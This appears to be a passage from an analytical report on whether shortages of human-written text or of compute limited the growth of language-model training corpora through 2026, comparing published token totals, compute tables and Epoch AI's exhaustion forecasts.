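The figure of 150 trillion tokens is also implausible. It implies that OpenAI trained one model on more than six times as much text as a smaller model released the same day. The larger model would have had about 29,000 tokens per active parameter, nine times the already extreme ratio for MiMo-V2.5. More likely, the two models had similar corpora and OpenAI spent the extra compute on later training. The entry is therefore not good evidence that anyone has trained on 150 trillion tokens, let alone on that much distinct human text.

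### Was text scarce?

How much text a developer can use depends on whether it draws on Common Crawl or the whole indexed web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that, after filtering, Common Crawl has 13 to 52 trillion tokens and the whole indexed web has 51 to 204 trillion.

The largest text corpora, at 33 and 36 trillion tokens, are near the middle of the range for Common Crawl. A developer that got its web pages from that archive could have used most of the good ones, and would have needed to crawl the rest of the web itself to keep its corpus growing. This would explain why several companies ended up with similar totals. But the comparison is rough, because their corpora also contain code, books, papers and synthetic text that did not come from Common Crawl.

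Zhipu searched harder for useful text for GLM-5. It added a second classifier to find good pages that its standard filters had missed. Another classifier, developed with Wikipedia entries and labels from a language model, picked out pages with uncommon knowledge from medium- to low-quality text. For code, Zhipu collected newer copies of public repositories and more web pages containing code, which gave it 28% more distinct tokens after it removed near-duplicates. These methods enlarged the corpus but took more effort than downloading another archive.

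The most valuable kinds of training data grow slowly. NVIDIA released a collection of new code, dated up to September 2025, from GitHub, the largest host of public software. It holds 173 billion tokens, less than 1% of the amount NVIDIA used to pretrain Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Some developers have also paid for text. According to a June 2025 US court ruling in a copyright case against Anthropic, the company bought millions of printed books and scanned them. At 125,000 tokens per book, 5 million books would come to about 0.6 trillion tokens, or 2% of a corpus the size of DeepSeek's. Buying this many books makes sense for the quality of the writing or to reduce legal risk, but it adds little to the total.

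Less text is available in languages other than English. Although SK Telecom is a Korean company, its *A.X K2 Technical Report* shows a planned training mix that was 73% English in the first stage and 90% in the last. That may partly reflect a choice to use English for mathematics and code. DeepSeek built a larger multilingual corpus for V4 to improve the model's knowledge of other cultures, so it had not exhausted non-English text when it trained V3.

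If a general shortage of text had stopped these developers from growing their corpora, they would probably have repeated the text they had. DeepSeek's corpus held more than 32 trillion tokens and V4-Pro processed 33 trillion, or about one pass. Three more passes would have brought the total to around 130 trillion tokens and, according to Muennighoff and colleagues' results, reduced the value of each token only slightly. DeepSeek may have repeated some sources within the corpus, but it evidently did not need to repeat the whole corpus several times.

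### Were chips the limit?

Other developers trained their largest models on less text than they had collected. The K2 team prepared a corpus of 22 trillion tokens and trained models of 4 to 36 billion parameters on about that much, according to *K2-Horizon*. It trained its largest model, with 375 billion parameters, on only 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion in the next stage. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.5-Pro on 21 trillion fewer tokens than the smaller MiMo-V2.5. SK Telecom planned a first stage of about 8 trillion tokens for A.X K2 but stopped after 6.4 trillion.

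The cost of training is the simplest explanation, because training a larger model takes more compute per token. The table shows the compute these totals required.

| Model | Active parameters | Trillion tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 15 billion | 48 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 billion | 27 | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
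| Llama 3.1-405B, from 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

In the two years after Llama 3.1, no model in the table used more than about a quarter as much compute. Developers reached larger token totals by training models with far fewer active parameters, which they can keep doing only as long as smaller models are acceptable. With the same compute, DeepSeek would have had to cut V4-Pro from 49 billion active parameters to 28 billion to train it on the 58 trillion tokens that the forecast projected for 2026.

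DeepSeek's own tests show what it would have risked. They compare the two V4 models with V3.2, an update of V3, all before RL.

| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Trillion tokens | About 16 | 32 | 33 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 65.5% | 68.3% | 73.5% |
| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 28.3% | 30.1% | 55.2% |
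| FACTS Parametric (facts) | 27.1% | 33.9% | 62.6% |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 63.9% | 56.8% | 59.2% |

V4-Flash had about twice as much text as V3.2 and roughly a third of the active parameters, yet did slightly better on exams and tests of facts. More text can therefore make up for a smaller model, although DeepSeek had also improved the model's design and the quality of the data. V4-Pro processed almost the same amount of text as V4-Flash but scored 25 points higher on one test of facts and 29 points higher on the other. Most of that difference must come from model size. A developer in DeepSeek's position that wanted a more knowledgeable model would have gained more from more chips than from another 20 trillion tokens.

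The companies' own accounts also point to compute as a constraint. *GLM-5* names compute requirements and adapting models to real-world work as the main bottlenecks, and does not list data among them. It also says that sparse attention, which processes long documents with less compute, allowed a bigger model and more training text. This seems wrong, because Zhipu introduced sparse attention only after the main training and used it for just 20 billion tokens. A newsletter article, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, reports that Moonshot ran short of compute after K3's release and had to stop taking new subscribers. The shortage was of chips to run the model, but the same chips could have been used for training.

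Limited compute is thus the best-supported explanation of why corpora stopped growing at the developers who publish their totals. It does not apply to the leading laboratories, because Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year.

### Did reinforcement learning take the compute?

Developers may also have limited their use of text because they preferred to spend compute on RL. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* summarizes Moonshot's argument that, over the previous two years, open developers had rapidly increased the compute they used for RL and for running their models but had barely increased the scale of pretraining. Most of their models had stayed at about a trillion parameters. Moonshot expected this to make open models more alike and leave them further behind the best closed ones. For K3, it increased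 the scale of pretraining as well as the compute for RL and for running the model, and created 51.2 million isolated computer environments to train and test the model on practical tasks.

Pretraining compute kept growing at DeepSeek and Zhipu, which suggests that RL had not displaced pretraining. At DeepSeek it rose from 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 to 9.7 × 10^24 for V4-Pro, or about 2.2-fold a year. Most of the increase came from training on more text, as the number of tokens grew 2.2-fold between the two models and the number of active parameters 1.3-fold. At Zhipu, pretraining compute rose by more than half in the six months between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. RL used an estimated 1% to 6% as much compute as pretraining for K2-Horizon, the only case where public figures allow an estimate.

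RL may still have slowed the growth of pretraining, because companies could have used the same chips to train on more text. RL could be a much larger factor at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which have more compute and do not publish how they divide it. There is little sign that RL is the main reason corpora are not larger at the developers that do publish figures.

### Epoch AI's view in September 2025

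*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates the stock of public human text at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, the same range as in 2024. It concludes that the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030 if trends continue, especially with overtraining. This is a little firmer than the 2024 forecast, whose range of dates runs to 2032. But Epoch AI did not expect training data as a whole, which includes more than human text, to run out by 2030.

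It had to include data other than text to reach that conclusion. It projects a thousandfold increase in compute by 2030, which would take Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP to 5 × 10^29. A compute-optimal run of that size would need about 1,300 trillion tokens, which is more than even the top of the interval for text.

The report says images, video and audio might increase the stock tenfold or more. If training data kept growing 2.7-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for frontier language models, a tenfold increase would cover 2.3 years of growth. The report cautions that the extra material helps only if it improves valuable abilities as much as text does, and that models still did worse at answering questions about pictures than about text. The other possible source was synthetic data.

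Two of the report's expectations fit the totals published in 2026. Datasets did grow more slowly, though the shift to reasoning training was probably not the main reason at the companies that disclosed their dataset sizes. The report also expected a shift toward images and other media, and Xiaomi and Moonshot both added these to their training. Images may not add much to a corpus, however. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) recommends mixing them in from early in training at a low proportion, which would leave most of the training to text.

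According to the report, compute was more of a bottleneck than data for general-purpose models. It estimated that developers could keep scaling for at least a few more years with existing public text and other media. DeepSeek and the K2 team left some text unused or unrepeated, which is consistent with that judgment.

### The 2024 forecast in December 2026

No developer is known to have used the full stock of text, but this does not yet contradict the forecast, whose 80% interval began in 2026. Developers who publish their totals have become less likely to reach full use early. If the effective stock had grown by 5% a year, it would have been about 330 trillion tokens in spring 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total was 10% of that, compared with 11% for Qwen3's a year earlier. Xiaomi's total was less than 15%, even with everything counted as text.

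The estimate of the stock remains untested. No one can judge it until developers either train on much more than the filtered 100 trillion tokens or look for that much text and fail to find it. The forecast of growth was accurate for the first year, but the largest known training totals then fell behind it.

A new calculation starts from DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens in April 2026 and keeps the effective stock at 300 trillion. It shows how much the projected exhaustion date depends on whether corpora start growing again.

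| Annual growth in tokens processed | Date of full use |
|---|---|
| 2.4-fold, as in the 2024 forecast | Late 2028 |
| 1.8-fold, DeepSeek's own rate from V3 to V4 | Early 2030 |
| 1.33-fold, from Qwen3 to MiMo-V2.5 | End of 2033 |
| None | Never |

At the forecast's growth rate, human text would still run out close to the forecast's median date of 2028, because Qwen3's corpus was larger than projected, which offset part of the later slowdown. Starting from Xiaomi's 48 trillion tokens would make the date five months earlier, and assuming that the stock of text grows by 5% a year would make it about three months later.

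For a disclosed training run to reach 300 trillion tokens by the end of 2032, totals would have to grow by about 40% a year from DeepSeek's level, or by nearly 50% if the stock of human text also grows. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's totals both grew faster than that between their last two models, but the record for text was not growing.
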